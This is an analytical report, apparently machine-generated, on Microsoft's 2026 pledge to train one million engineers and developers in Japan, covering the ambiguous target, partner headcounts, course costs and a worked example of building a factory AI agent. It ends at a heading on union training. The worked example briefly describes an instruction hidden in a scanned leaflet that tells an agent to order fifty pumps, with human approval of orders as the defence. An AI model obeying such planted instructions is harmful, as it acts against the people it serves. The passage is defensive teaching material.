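# Microsoft's pledge to train one million engineers and developers in Japan by 2030

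## What Microsoft announced in Tokyo on 3 April 2026

On 3 April 2026, Microsoft committed to train one million engineers and developers in Japan by 2030. The Japanese technology companies Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and SoftBank will take part. The courses cover Microsoft's tools for writing software and working with AI. The commitment is part of Microsoft's larger plan to invest $10 billion (about ¥1.6 trillion) in Japan from 2026 through 2029.

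Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, presented the plan during a visit to Tokyo. According to Jiji Press' *Microsoft to Invest Record 10 B. Dlrs in Japan*, it is the company's largest single financial commitment in the country. In its previous commitment, in April 2024, Microsoft (2024) promised $2.9 billion over two years for cloud and AI infrastructure in Japan, along with AI training for more than three million people, a target the company says it has now passed. Average annual spending would rise by roughly 70 percent, from $1.45 billion under the old plan to $2.5 billion under the new one, though Microsoft's announcement contains no year-by-year figures.

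Microsoft explained the timing by pointing to how quickly AI has spread in Japan. It estimates that nearly one in five working-age people there now uses generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request), compared with about one in six worldwide. It also reported that 94 percent of the companies in the Nikkei 225, Japan's best-known share index, use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into its office software. A company can count as a user even if only a few of its employees have the assistant, so the second figure is weaker evidence of widespread use than it looks.

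### Technology, Trust and Talent

The Technology part of Microsoft's three-part plan covers computing infrastructure. Cloud computing means renting computing power and storage over the internet instead of buying and maintaining one's own computers. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, also rents out AI models. Building and running those models takes large numbers of GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Microsoft intends to expand its own infrastructure in Japan and to let Azure customers use GPUs run there by SoftBank and by Sakura Internet, a cloud provider based in Osaka.

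Microsoft is involving domestic operators for data residency, which means keeping data on machines inside a given country. It expects the demand to come from companies that put AI into robots and precision manufacturing, and from developers of Japanese large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Microsoft may also have a more practical motive, because using GPUs in a partner's building avoids some of the difficulty of building data centres in Japan. Black Belt News Network (2026) reported that limited space and relatively expensive electricity hold back construction there.

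Some of what Microsoft listed under Technology was already on sale. Azure Local, a version of Azure that runs on a customer's own machines, has been able to work without a connection to the public cloud since February 2026. GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing program code, now lets large customers keep their code in Japan. Both fit the theme of keeping data in the country, but Microsoft gave no figure for either, so it is hard to say how much of the $10 billion they account for, if any.

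The work on trust is mostly about cybersecurity and involves public bodies. Microsoft will exchange threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) with Japan's National Cybersecurity Office so that both can detect and stop attacks earlier. It will also draw on its experience with other governments to support the use of AI and secure cloud services in Japan. Its digital crime investigators will lead work with the National Police Agency to find and shut down the computer systems that criminals rely on. In 2025, they cooperated with the agency and the Japan Cybercrime Control Center to help break up international scam networks operating in India.

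Microsoft used the verbs "continue" and "deepen" for most of this cooperation, accurately, since much of it existed before April 2026. The company gave no staff numbers, budget or target that would let an outsider judge whether the cooperation had deepened.

Microsoft also announced a $1 million grant programme for researchers in Japan who want to run large AI analyses and simulations, and a fellowship for future research leaders. The grant programme is the only item in the plan with its own dollar figure, which equals one ten-thousandth of the $10 billion.

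The pledge to train one million engineers and developers belongs to the talent part of the announcement. Microsoft calls this training "skilling", a term that covers anything from a short online lesson to a certified course. Microsoft is also opening introductory AI courses to about 580,000 workers through Denki Rengo, a union in the electrical, electronics and information industries. It is supporting teachers and non-profit organisations, and it has joined a consortium that trains people for the semiconductor industry on the southern island of Kyushu.

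### The meeting with Prime Minister Takaichi

Smith met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi at her office on the day of the announcement. A photograph of the meeting published by Black Belt News Network also shows the presidents of Sakura Internet, SoftBank Corp. and Microsoft Japan, and Toshiro Ino, a vice minister at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). This group would suit a discussion of data centres. SoftBank is the only one of the five companies in the engineer programme represented in the photograph, and it is also an infrastructure partner.

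"We are making the biggest investment decision in Japan," Smith told Takaichi at the opening of their meeting, which reporters could listen to, according to Bernama's *MICROSOFT TO MAKE US$10 BLN AI-RELATED INVESTMENT IN JAPAN* (2026), which carried a report by Kyodo News. He added that the money would go to people and cybersecurity as well as technology. Takaichi called the plan "very meaningful" for Japan's data sovereignty, the idea that data should be subject to the laws of the country where people create, collect or store it. This goes further than data residency, which concerns only where the machines are located.

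An official with access to the meeting later reported that Takaichi also said she was "delighted by one of the largest-ever investments in Japan". Taken alone, this could mean one of the largest investments there by any company. In her written comment for Microsoft's announcement, she more narrowly called it Microsoft's "largest-ever investment in Japan", which agrees with Jiji Press's report. Smith told journalists afterwards that he hoped Microsoft would help improve national cybersecurity and Japanese workers' AI skills, Jiji Press reported.

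Takaichi did not mention the million engineers in any of these remarks. Her written comment covers domestic investment and the use of SoftBank's and Sakura Internet's GPUs through a cloud service, which she considered highly significant for data sovereignty. Takuya Hirai, a member of the House of Representatives who chairs a policy group on the digital society, did bring up training in the same announcement, praising Microsoft for supporting growth through "AI infrastructure and human capital".

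Microsoft presented every part of the plan, including the training, as a response to two government aims: growth investment and economic security. Growth investment means spending on advanced technologies that the government expects to grow the economy. Economic security means protecting the technologies and supplies a country depends on against disruption or pressure from abroad. Microsoft connected the cybersecurity work to economic security, and the training to a shortage of 3.26 million AI and robotics workers that METI projects for 2040. On its data-centre website, Microsoft also advertised the plan as support for "strengthening national power".

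The announcement fits government policy. Three weeks before Smith's visit, a deputy minister read out a message from the prime minister at an international meeting on AI rules. In the message, *広島 AI プロセス・フレンズグループ第２回対面会合 高市総理メッセージ*, Takaichi (2026) described AI as the linchpin of her growth strategy since she took office in October 2025. By June the government was planning public and private investment of about ¥370 trillion through 2040, with AI, semiconductors and space among the favoured sectors, according to India Gazette's *Japan plans major AI, chip and space investment push*. Microsoft's ¥1.6 trillion is less than half a percent of that sum, though it covers four years and the government's figure covers about fourteen.

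Economic security also gives the government a reason to support domestic AI. In July it committed up to ¥1 trillion over five years to a SoftBank-led consortium that is to build a Japanese AI model. Chen (2026) explained in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* that the purpose is partly to rely less on American and Chinese technology. Japan is thus welcoming an American supplier while paying for an alternative, and SoftBank has a part in both efforts. The two aims are compatible, but pursuing both means that Takaichi's welcome for Microsoft's plan does not show that the government has settled on Microsoft's tools as the ones Japanese engineers should learn.

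### What kind of promise it is

The engineer programme is a public commitment with a target Microsoft set itself. No published document lets the Japanese government or anyone else hold the company to it. A firmer promise would normally leave evidence, such as a contract with the five companies, an agreement with the government, a budget or a timetable.

No contract with the five companies has come to light. Microsoft wrote that it would train the million "in collaboration with" them, but did not say how many people each would train or enrol, or who would pay. The announcement includes comments from nine people, none of whom works for Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC or NTT Data. One is SoftBank's president, Junichi Miyakawa, but he discusses only computing infrastructure. Businesses seldom publish such contracts, so this is weak evidence about what the companies have agreed in private. Still, the public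 has only Microsoft's account of what the five have taken on.

Microsoft stated that domestic providers "will offer" GPU services through Azure, but the plans may have been less settled than that wording suggests. On the same day, Sakura Internet, which as a listed company has to keep its investors informed, said in *Regarding Certain Media Reports Concerning the Company* (2026) that it was in discussions with Microsoft but that "no specific matters have been determined at this time". If the headline infrastructure deal was at that stage, the training arrangements may have been no further along. Microsoft's announcement did not include the five companies' own accounts of the training, so there is nothing comparable to check it against.

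In its one-sentence official record of Smith's visit, the Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2026) noted that Takaichi received a courtesy call from Smith and others, and mentioned no agreement. The office gave more detail about a visit two years earlier. *Courtesy call on Prime Minister KISHIDA by Microsoft Vice Chair and President* (2024) summarizes a twenty-minute conversation between Smith and Fumio Kishida, the prime minister at the time, including what each man said. But under Takaichi the office has also used the one-sentence form for other companies, for example in *Courtesy Call from Mr. Hiroo Ota, President and CEO of Kioxia Corporation* (2026), about a visit by two makers of memory chips. The short notice is therefore no sign of coolness toward Microsoft.

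Microsoft has also not published a budget for the training. Kim (2026), in *Microsoft to invest $10 billion in Japan*, reported for Reuters that the investment includes training the one million engineers and developers, and Black Belt News Network reported that it includes funds for that purpose, but neither gave an amount. Microsoft has not published a breakdown of the $10 billion among Technology, Trust and Talent, so the training's share is unknown. Public funding for AI in Japan can be more detailed. For instance, the consortium building the Japanese AI model is to receive ¥387.3 billion in fiscal year 2026, and Chen reported that further payments depend on how the work progresses.

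Microsoft set a deadline of 2030 but announced no interim targets and no start date for the count. If "by 2030" means before that year begins, the company has 45 months from the announcement and would have to train about 22,000 people a month. If it means by the end of 2030, the company has 57 months and would have to train about 17,500 a month, but the training would run a year longer than the $10 billion plan it is supposed to be part of.

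## Who the one million engineers and developers would be

Microsoft would have to train 17,500 to 22,000 people a month, and it described them in two ways in the same announcement. In the opening paragraph, it promised to train more than one million "engineers, developers, and workers across Japan's most strategically important industries". Later, in the passage on the five companies, it committed to training one million "engineers and developers in Japan", without mentioning workers or strategic industries.

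### The competing wordings

The biggest difference is that the later passage drops "workers," which covers nearly everyone with a job. An accountant at a chip factory would therefore count only toward the target in the opening paragraph. The opening paragraph is narrower in one respect, though, because it is limited to certain industries. Microsoft did not list them, but a programmer who maintains a supermarket chain's website would probably count only toward the later target, since groceries are unlikely to be among those industries.

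Two readings would reconcile the passages. Microsoft may have meant the opening as a total for all its training. One million engineers and developers plus about 580,000 members of the union Denki Rengo makes about 1.58 million people, which is more than one million. Or it may have meant one million people in all, including union members. In that case, if every member took a course, Microsoft would need only about 420,000 engineers and developers to reach its goal.

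The one million figure is more likely a total for all the training. Microsoft gave the union programme its own paragraph, partner and number, and it introduced the new training as reaching both the "enterprise technology workforce" and "frontline industrial sectors", which sound like two groups of people. The groups may overlap, because Denki Rengo's members work in the same industries as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. A software engineer at one of those companies could belong to the union and take courses through either programme, and Microsoft has not said whether it would count that engineer once or twice.

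News outlets described the group differently. Reuters and Technology Record's *Microsoft to invest $10 billion in Japan between 2026 and 2029* kept "engineers and developers". The headline of Allwork.Space's *Microsoft To Invest $10B In Japan AI Expansion* used the broader "1 Million Workers", which would include accountants. Jiji Press used a narrower description, reporting that Microsoft aimed to "foster one million AI developers and engineers".

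Microsoft's English announcement promised to train engineers, without "AI" in front of the word. Adding "AI" makes the group much smaller. Someone who has spent twenty years maintaining a bank's payment system is an engineer, but few people would call that person an AI engineer. Replacing "train" with "foster" also changes the meaning, because it suggests that people will leave the programme in a new occupation. An experienced engineer who learns a new tool usually goes back to the same job.

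The Decoder's *Microsoft is betting $10 billion on Japan's AI future* repeats Microsoft's wording for the target but compares it with a projected shortage of AI and robotics "specialists". Readers could easily conclude that Japan will gain a million specialists. METI's own category of AI and robotics workers is broader and includes mechanical engineers who would use the technology without specialising in it.

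Microsoft avoided most of these difficulties in 2024, when it promised AI training to more than three million "people", because it could count them without checking their occupations. The 2026 pledge is stricter. It names two occupations, so Microsoft now needs to know what its trainees do for a living as well as how many there are.

Wording can also differ between Microsoft's English and Japanese texts. In the English version of its case study of Denki Rengo, the company and the union "now offer" courses to the 580,000 members, but in the Japanese version they are aiming to provide them. The Japanese text is less help in settling who counts as an engineer, because it uses *enjinia* for "engineers", a loanword about as broad as the English word. Official statistics generally use an older word, *gijutsusha*, which covers many kinds of technical specialist and needs a qualifier to mean those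 who work with computers.

### What the two job titles cover

Microsoft did not define "engineer" or "developer". "Developer" usually means someone who writes software. "Engineer" covers many more jobs, and the five companies together employ people in most of them.

Fujitsu, NEC and NTT Data are system integrators, companies that design, build and run computer systems for other organisations. They employ many system engineers, who work out what a client needs, write the specifications and supervise the programming. Some write very little code themselves. Hitachi also makes trains and electrical equipment, so it needs mechanical and electrical engineers, and SoftBank needs network engineers for its mobile network. All of these people would normally be called engineers, but a course on writing software with AI would be much more useful to some than to others.

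"AI engineer" is no clearer, because people work with AI in at least four quite different ways:

- Model builders collect data and use it to train AI models. The work takes a good deal of mathematics, and few companies do it at scale. Engineers in the SoftBank-led consortium that is to build a Japanese AI model belong here.
- Application developers connect an existing model to other software, for example so that a bank's staff can search its contracts by asking questions.
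- Engineers who use AI tools ask an assistant to write, explain or check code. The product they are working on may have nothing to do with AI.
- Office workers use an assistant to summarise meetings or draft letters.

The courses, as Microsoft has described them, best suit application developers and engineers who use AI tools. Azure and Microsoft Foundry, a service for building applications from existing AI models, are mainly for application developers. GitHub Copilot, which writes and suggests code, is for anyone who programs. Model builders could use Azure's GPUs, and Foundry lets customers adapt a model to their own data. But Microsoft did not mention teaching anyone to design or train a new model, so "AI engineers" in the strict sense would be a poor description of the million.

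Unlike the other items on the list, Microsoft 365 Copilot is just as useful to people in sales or accounts as it is to engineers, who can use it for reports and meetings. Including it in a programme for engineers makes sense, but it also means that Microsoft could fill many places with office workers while teaching only what it had announced.

AI tools are making it harder to say who is a developer. A factory planner who has never learned a programming language can now describe a small scheduling program to an assistant and get one that works. A planner who does this every week could arguably be called a developer, though a company hiring developers would probably disagree. A count based on what people can produce would be larger than one based on their occupations, and Microsoft has not said which it prefers.

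### A million people out of how many?

In Japan's 2020 census, roughly 1.25 million people gave their occupation as some kind of information-processing or communications engineer. This category includes system designers and programmers and is the nearest official equivalent to "IT engineer". One million people would be 80 percent of that group. The workforce has probably grown since, but even if it has reached 1.5 million, Microsoft and its partners would have to train two-thirds of the country's IT engineers.

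The census also makes it very unlikely that Microsoft means a million new engineers. Adding that many would increase the 2020 workforce by 80 percent, to about 2.25 million, and would more than cover the shortage of up to 790,000 technology professionals by 2030 that Microsoft mentions in its case study of the union. Most of the million must therefore already work as engineers or developers, or be people whom the census puts in other occupations. Microsoft's phrase "enterprise technology workforce" also suggests people who already have jobs.

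The five companies have too few employees to supply a million people themselves. In spring 2025, Hitachi had about 280,000 employees, NTT Data just under 200,000, Fujitsu and NEC a little over 100,000 each, and SoftBank Corp. about 55,000. The total was roughly 750,000 worldwide, including staff at subsidiaries and employees in sales, personnel and accounts.

The total in Japan is much smaller. More than half of Hitachi's and NTT Data's employees work abroad, and subtracting only half of their staff leaves about 510,000. This is an upper limit, because Fujitsu and NEC have employees abroad too. Since Microsoft committed to training people "in Japan", an NTT Data programmer in India should not count. Jiji Press named the partner as NTT Data Japan Corp., the group's domestic business, which fits that reading.

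Microsoft has described the five companies as "a significant share of Japan's enterprise technology capacity", without giving a number. That description is fair, but the companies would reach at most about half of the target even if they trained every one of their employees in Japan. Splitting the target equally would give each company 200,000 people to train, several times SoftBank Corp.'s entire staff.

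### People outside the five companies

At least half of the million would therefore have to come from elsewhere. Working with the five companies does not limit the programme to their employees, but Microsoft has not said who else may take part.

Counting subcontractors could close more of the gap than counting subsidiaries, which the group headcounts already include. Large Japanese system integrators often win a contract and pass much of the programming to smaller firms, some of which pass part of it on again. Programmers at these smaller firms write software for Fujitsu's or NTT Data's clients without working for either company. Of all the outsiders, they have the strongest case for being included. They fit the description "engineers and developers" at least as well as the managers who hire them, and training only the managers would miss many of the people who write the code.

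Trainees could also come from the five companies' customers, which include banks, hospitals, manufacturers and public bodies. Many of these have their own technical departments. A system integrator that installs an Azure system for an insurer might well train the insurer's engineers to run it. Those engineers would count under the wording of the later passage, but the insurer's claims handlers who attended a session on Microsoft 365 Copilot would not.

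It is less clear whether students would count. Microsoft wrote that the five companies would help "strengthen the pipeline of talent", a term that normally includes people entering a field. A computer science student can write software, but someone who has not yet started work is not an engineer by occupation. The phrase "engineers and developers" could be stretched a little to include students on technical courses, but it would become meaningless if it included every schoolchild who tries an AI lesson.

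Some learners may also have no connection to any of the five companies. Part of the training will take place online, so a freelance developer in Osaka could in principle complete the same lessons as a Hitachi employee. If Microsoft counted the freelancer, it would be hard to tell how much the five companies had contributed to the total. If Microsoft left the freelancer out, it would have to identify which learners the companies had brought in.

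Given the headcounts, Microsoft almost has to include people from outside the five companies. Doing so isn't dishonest, and some of them may benefit more than the companies' own staff. But training a million people mostly from the five companies and their subcontractors would be a very different result from training a million who are largely customers' employees and university students, and Microsoft could report either in the same words.

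### Three borderline cases

Three invented trainees show how much depends on the wording. The table assumes that each of them completes a course.

| Trainee | "Engineers, developers, and workers" (Microsoft's opening) | "Engineers and developers" (Microsoft's passage on the five companies) | "AI developers and engineers" (Jiji Press) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTT Data programmer who already holds an Azure credential | Yes | Yes | Only if the job involves AI |
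| Hitachi factory engineer | Yes | Yes, if "engineer" is not limited to IT | Only if the job involves AI |
| SoftBank salesperson who takes a Copilot course | Probably | No | No |

The NTT Data programmer has the right occupation, employer and country, but it is unclear what the programme would add. The programmer's credential, a certificate or badge for completing a course or passing an exam, shows that they learned to use Azure before the programme began, so it would be odd to count that again. A new course on GitHub Copilot would be a better reason to count them, because it would teach them something the earlier credential did not cover. The programmer may also be one of the 3.4 million people Microsoft says it has trained since 2024, and the announcement does not rule out counting the same person under both pledges.

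The Hitachi engineer maintains robots on a production line and writes no software. They are an engineer in the everyday sense but fall outside the census group of roughly 1.25 million. Counting such engineers would give Microsoft many more people to train. It would also fit Microsoft's stated purpose for the training, since METI's projected shortage includes mechanical engineers. But the training's usefulness to them would depend on which product it covered. A course on Foundry might help the engineer build a system that spots faulty parts in photographs. A course on Microsoft 365 Copilot would mostly help with writing maintenance reports, and a clerk would get the same kind of help from it.

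The salesperson works for one of the five companies and learns one of the five products, but should not be counted, because selling phone contracts is neither engineering nor software development. Under the opening wording, the same person would probably qualify as a worker if Microsoft considers telecommunications strategically important. To exclude the salesperson, Microsoft or SoftBank would have to record each trainee's occupation, because a count of finished courses would not separate salespeople from engineers and developers.

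## What the courses teach and how the five companies take part

Microsoft said trainees will study Azure, Microsoft Foundry, GitHub, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot online and in hands-on sessions. These products differ greatly in difficulty, so Microsoft could not judge how much trainees had learned just by recording their occupations. The announcement gave no syllabus, minimum hours or required exam. The nearest substitute is Microsoft's existing catalogue of courses and certifications, which is open to anyone, but the engineer programme may use something different.

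### The five products

Azure is the broadest of the five. Engineers who build on it have to decide which servers, databases and AI models to rent, who may use them and how to keep the bill down. A mistake can expose a client's data or leave expensive machines running all weekend. The Japanese training company Trainocate charges ¥66,000 including tax for a course on the basics, according to its price list, *Microsoft認定資格対応研修一覧*.

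Microsoft Foundry runs on Azure. *New Microsoft Certified* (Munson, 2026) describes it as a single platform for managing models, configuring agents and evaluating the results. An agent is an AI program that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching a database and then filling in a form. To use Foundry well, a developer needs to know how to pick a model, connect it to a company's data and check whether its answers are right.

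GitHub keeps a history of every change to the code stored there. It relies on Git, a free tool that lets several programmers work on copies of the same code and then combine their changes. Learning the commands takes a few days, and what remains to learn is mostly how to work with other people. Microsoft gives 30 percent of the marks in its beginner's GitHub exam to collaboration features and only 8 percent to work with code repositories.

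Besides suggesting code, GitHub Copilot can make larger changes on request. Programmers can get their first suggestion within minutes, but knowing when to reject one is harder because wrong code often looks right. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot* certification also covers privacy settings and content exclusions, which keep chosen files away from the tool. A system integrator working on a bank's code would want its staff to understand those settings before they started.

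Microsoft 365 Copilot requires the least technical knowledge. Trainocate recommends AB-730, an exam for business users, to people who want to use Copilot well in everyday work. Engineers can also publish an agent from Foundry into Microsoft 365 Copilot so that colleagues can use the agent from their office software.

### Courses for beginners, developers and specialists

A beginner could start with AI-901, an exam on the basics of AI on Azure. According to Microsoft's *Exam AI-901*, 40 to 45 percent of the marks are for AI concepts and responsible use, and the rest are for building simple things in Foundry. The exam is available in Japanese. HPE's *Introduction to AI in Azure (AI-901T00)* is a one-day course that prepares people for it.

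AI-901 is less accessible to non-programmers than its predecessor, AI-900, which Microsoft scheduled for retirement on 30 June 2026. AI-900 candidates needed only a basic understanding of AI and could prepare without seeing any code, but AI-901 candidates should also be familiar with the programming language Python. If Microsoft made AI-901 the minimum for the engineer programme, it would exclude many of the office workers who may or may not count towards the million.

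For a working developer, the closest match to the announced training is AI-103, an exam on building AI applications and agents with Foundry. The supervised exam lasts 120 minutes, and candidates should have written applications in Python. In May 2026 Microsoft was still testing the exam and offered it only in English, which would discourage many engineers in Japan. Microsoft usually updates its translated exams about eight weeks after the English versions, but does not translate every exam. Candidates who cannot take an exam in their preferred language can ask for 30 more minutes, according to Microsoft's *Study guide for Exam AI-103*.

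The AI-103 course takes four days and costs $2,595 in the United States, according to Fast Lane's *Develop AI Apps and Agents on Azure (AI-103T00)*. Trainocate charges ¥308,000 for it in Japan, or about $1,900 at the exchange rate Microsoft used for its announcement.

Developers who mainly want help writing code could take the GitHub Copilot exam instead. It lasts 100 minutes, is available in Japanese and costs $99 in the United States, according to the online course provider Udemy. LevelUp's *GH-300* is a ten-hour, self-paced online course for the exam, in Japanese.

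Specialists have several options. AI-300 covers keeping machine-learning and generative AI systems running, and AZ-305 covers designing whole systems on Azure. *The AI job boom continues* (LaBelle and Saleh Eldin, 2026) describes two others, AB-620 for developers who build complex agents in Copilot Studio and AB-100 for architects who plan how a business will use agents. AB-100 candidates must also hold a current certification at the level below. Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product, is not among the five in the announcement, so AI-300 and AZ-305 fit the engineer programme better.

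Trainocate's prices, which include tax, give an idea of the cost in Japan. It listed the beginner's course under the old exam number.

| Learner | Course | Course only | Course and exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | AI-900, predecessor of AI-901 | ¥71,500 | ¥84,700 |
| Working developer | AI-103, AI applications and agents | ¥308,000 | ¥330,000 |
| Specialist in running AI systems | AI-300 | ¥308,000 | ¥330,000 |
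| Specialist in system design | AZ-305 | ¥286,000 | ¥308,000 |

These prices make it unlikely that most of the million people will take a four-day classroom course. Sending them all on the AI-103 course would cost ¥308 billion at Trainocate's rate, nearly a fifth of Microsoft's ¥1.6 trillion plan. With 20 people in each class, the organisers would also have to start roughly 900 to 1,100 classes every month until the deadline. Microsoft could negotiate a lower price or share the cost with employers, but it would still need enough teachers for that many classes.

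Online courses avoid most of that cost, and they can include practical work. LevelUp's *Build AI apps and agents with Azure* is a 12-hour, self-paced course with lessons and exercises. "Hands-on" in Microsoft's announcement could therefore mean a workshop with an instructor or exercises done alone at home. Both can work, though a beginner who gets stuck at home has nobody to ask.

Some of what the million learn will be out of date by 2030. Microsoft also planned to retire AI-102, the predecessor of AI-103, in June 2026. People who passed AI-102 keep their certification until it expires, but they have to pass AI-103 to get the new one. LaBelle and Saleh Eldin explained that this is the general rule because old and new exams do not measure the same skills. The change has made training more expensive too, since Trainocate charges a third more for the AI-103 course than for the AI-102 course.

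Developer certifications expire after a year unless the holder passes a free online assessment. Someone who passed AI-103 in early 2027 would have to renew three times to stay certified through the end of 2030. Beginner certifications never expire, so a person who passed a one-day beginner's course in 2026 could still hold a valid certificate in 2030 even if a more skilled colleague's had lapsed.

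### One developer, from enrolment to a working agent

Much of the developer-level material covers AI agents, which large Japanese companies are already using. Microsoft Japan said in July 2026 that 87 percent of Nikkei 225 companies use AI agents, according to クラウド Watch's *日経225企業の87％がAIエージェント活用、カギは「組織の再設計」* (2026). Like the figure for Microsoft 365 Copilot, this may include companies with very limited use, but it suggests that engineers who can build agents will find work.

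Suppose a Java programmer works for a small NEC subcontractor. NEC offers the subcontractor places in the programme, and the subcontractor signs the programmer up. The programmer's first project is for a factory that wants an AI agent to answer mechanics' questions about its machines and draft orders for spare parts.

The programmer cannot start with agents straight away. According to its official description, Microsoft's AI-103 course, *Develop AI apps and agents on Azure*, is for software engineers who know Python and have used APIs, which let one program call another. An experienced Java programmer would know about APIs but might need a few weeks to become comfortable in Python, and would also need the basics of Azure. They could then learn to build agents with Microsoft's *Develop AI agents on Azure*, a series of online lessons that runs from a first agent to groups of agents working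 together.

In Foundry, the programmer chooses a model and writes instructions for it. A large model usually answers difficult questions better, but it costs more and can be slower, so a smaller one might be better for a mechanic standing beside a stopped machine. The programmer tests a few versions of the agent in a window Microsoft calls a playground before anyone else uses it.

The model was not trained on the factory's manuals. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant text and gives it to the model along with the question. The programmer divides the manuals into short passages, and an AI model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a mechanic asks why a press has stopped, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages whose lists are closest to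 the question's. The agent can then answer from the manual and cite the page. Microsoft teaches this with Foundry IQ, a service that lets several agents share the same company documents.

To order a part, the agent also needs a tool, which is a short function that creates a draft order. The programmer writes the function and describes to the model what it does and what information it needs. The model cannot run the function itself, so it produces a request with a part number and a quantity, and other software runs the function and returns the result. If the factory's stock system supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI to other software, the programmer can connect the agent to it without writing a special function.

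Testing may take longer than building. The programmer might collect a hundred questions with known answers and check the agent's replies for invented part numbers, which would look as convincing as real ones. The AI-103 skills list includes detecting such fabrications and defending against instructions hidden in images. A scanned leaflet, for example, might contain an instruction to order fifty pumps. The programmer can limit the damage by letting the agent only draft orders, which a supervisor must approve.

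Finally, the programmer stores the code on GitHub and sets up automatic tests that run whenever the code changes. They publish the agent to Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, where the mechanics can use it. Someone then has to watch the agent's costs and errors for as long as the factory uses it, and a short course can only introduce this work.

Much of what the programmer has learned would be useful on Amazon's or Google's cloud, but some of it would not:

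| Task | Useful on any platform | Specific to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Managing code | Git, reviewing colleagues' changes | GitHub's settings and permissions |
| Choosing a model | Weighing accuracy, speed and cost | Foundry's range of models and usage limits |
| Searching documents | Dividing, indexing and retrieving text | Foundry IQ |
| Connecting tools | Writing functions, using MCP | Settings in Foundry Agent Service |
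| Testing | Writing test questions, finding invented answers | Foundry's evaluation tools |
| Releasing the agent | Approval steps, logs, cost control | Azure identities, Teams, Microsoft 365 Copilot |

The skills on the left are harder to learn and last longer. Microsoft's lessons also include two open standards from other AI companies, Anthropic's MCP and Google's A2A, which lets agents communicate with one another. Security skills are probably the hardest to transfer between clouds, because each cloud has its own system of identities and permissions. An engineer who assumes that two of them work alike could give an agent access to the wrong data.

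How much of the training a trainee can use elsewhere also depends on how they study. Planning AI systems and building generative AI and agents account for 55 to 65 percent of the AI-103 marks, and most of those tasks exist on every platform. But candidates also have to choose "the appropriate Foundry services" for a given job, which partly tests whether they know Microsoft's catalogue. A trainee who builds the factory agent will understand why it needs to search the manuals, while one who memorises product names the week before the exam may pass without understanding this.

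The AI-103 skills list does not include training new models from data, so a person who completed this route would be an application developer rather than a model builder.

### Why system integrators matter in Japan

The factory in this example hired a supplier because it had no programmers of its own, which is common in Japan. The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a Japanese government body, estimated that 72 percent of the country's IT workers were at IT companies in 2015, compared with about 35 percent in the United States. The rest worked for the businesses and public bodies that use the technology. Some Japanese businesses have hired more programmers since then, but the gap was so wide that it is unlikely to have closed.

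If the 72 percent share applied to the roughly 1.25 million IT engineers in the 2020 census, about 900,000 of them would have worked for suppliers. Where an American bank can train its own programmers to build agents, a Japanese bank more often depends on its system integrator having people who know how. Training one team at an integrator can also help several clients, because the team moves from project to project.

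This makes the five companies sensible partners for reaching engineers. It also gives Microsoft a commercial reason to work with them, since integrators often recommend the cloud service a client ends up using.

Training integrators may not be enough. A client with no technical staff may struggle to say what it needs or to judge what it receives. In the factory example, the supplier can test whether the agent finds the right page, but only the factory's staff know whether that page describes how its mechanics really repair the press. If all the training goes to suppliers, clients may also become even more dependent on them.

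The second is how integrators earn their money. Many charge by the person-month, the work one person does in a month. If GitHub Copilot cuts a job from six person-months to four, such an integrator loses a third of its income from the job. Its engineers could complete the course and then have little encouragement to use what they learned. The problem is smaller for integrators that charge a fixed price, because they keep the savings, and for those so short of staff that they turn work away. Engineers are scarce in Japan, so the latter case may be common.

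### The five companies

Microsoft did not assign the companies separate roles. Some are better suited than others to enrolling their own staff, teaching other people, or bringing in subcontractors and clients.

**Fujitsu**'s clients include government bodies, banks and manufacturers. In 2023 it signed a five-year partnership with Microsoft to develop cloud services. Microsoft's *Accelerating Japan's growth with AI* lists Fujitsu among the companies with specialised agents for their business operations, so the company could give trainees examples from its own offices as well as from client projects.

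Of the five companies, **Hitachi** has come closest to a trial run of the engineer programme. In June 2024 it announced a three-year collaboration with Microsoft, which the companies expected to be worth billions of dollars, and said it would train more than 50,000 "GenAI Professionals". The plan included Azure, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot, three of the five products in the new training. Hitachi owns Hitachi Academy, a training company that sells courses to other businesses, so it could teach people from outside the group. Hitachi's factories and railways would give engineers many chances to use AI on physical equipment.

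**NEC** is an integrator that also makes telecommunications equipment and facial-recognition systems. In 2021 it chose Azure as its preferred cloud platform under a multiyear partnership with Microsoft. NEC has also developed its own language model, cotomi, which it sells to Japanese businesses, so its engineers need to know when cotomi would suit a client better than a model from Microsoft's catalogue. Training in Foundry alone would not teach them that, although learning how to compare models in general would help.

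**NTT Data** has the largest internal training target of the five companies, at about 200,000 employees in generative AI. Fewer than 100,000 of them work in Japan and could count toward Microsoft's million. The group builds systems for banks and government agencies, where a faulty update can stop payments across the country. For its engineers, the lessons on testing, permissions and human approval may matter more than faster coding.

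**SoftBank**, unlike the other four companies, is mainly a mobile phone operator. It also sells cloud services and AI to businesses, and Microsoft lists it among the companies that use AI agents in their call centres. SoftBank has a joint venture with OpenAI to sell AI to Japanese companies, and those products partly compete with Microsoft's. Its most useful contribution to the programme may be its business customers, since it has fewer engineers to enrol than the integrators.

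The companies' own training schemes could supply some of the million without any new training. Even if all 50,000 of Hitachi's professionals worked in Japan and NTT Data trained all its employees there, the two schemes would provide fewer than 150,000 people, or less than 15 percent of the target. Some of them will have learned other companies' tools, and some finished before April 2026. But a Hitachi engineer who takes a GitHub Copilot course in 2027 could count toward both Hitachi's scheme and Microsoft's, and would probably have taken the course without Microsoft's pledge.

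## Training for union members, teachers, researchers and the chip industry

The other training in Microsoft's announcement is mostly for people who use software rather than build it, and the courses are less technical than the engineer programme. The main exception is CyberSmart AI, a course for people who defend computer networks.

### The Denki Rengo partnership

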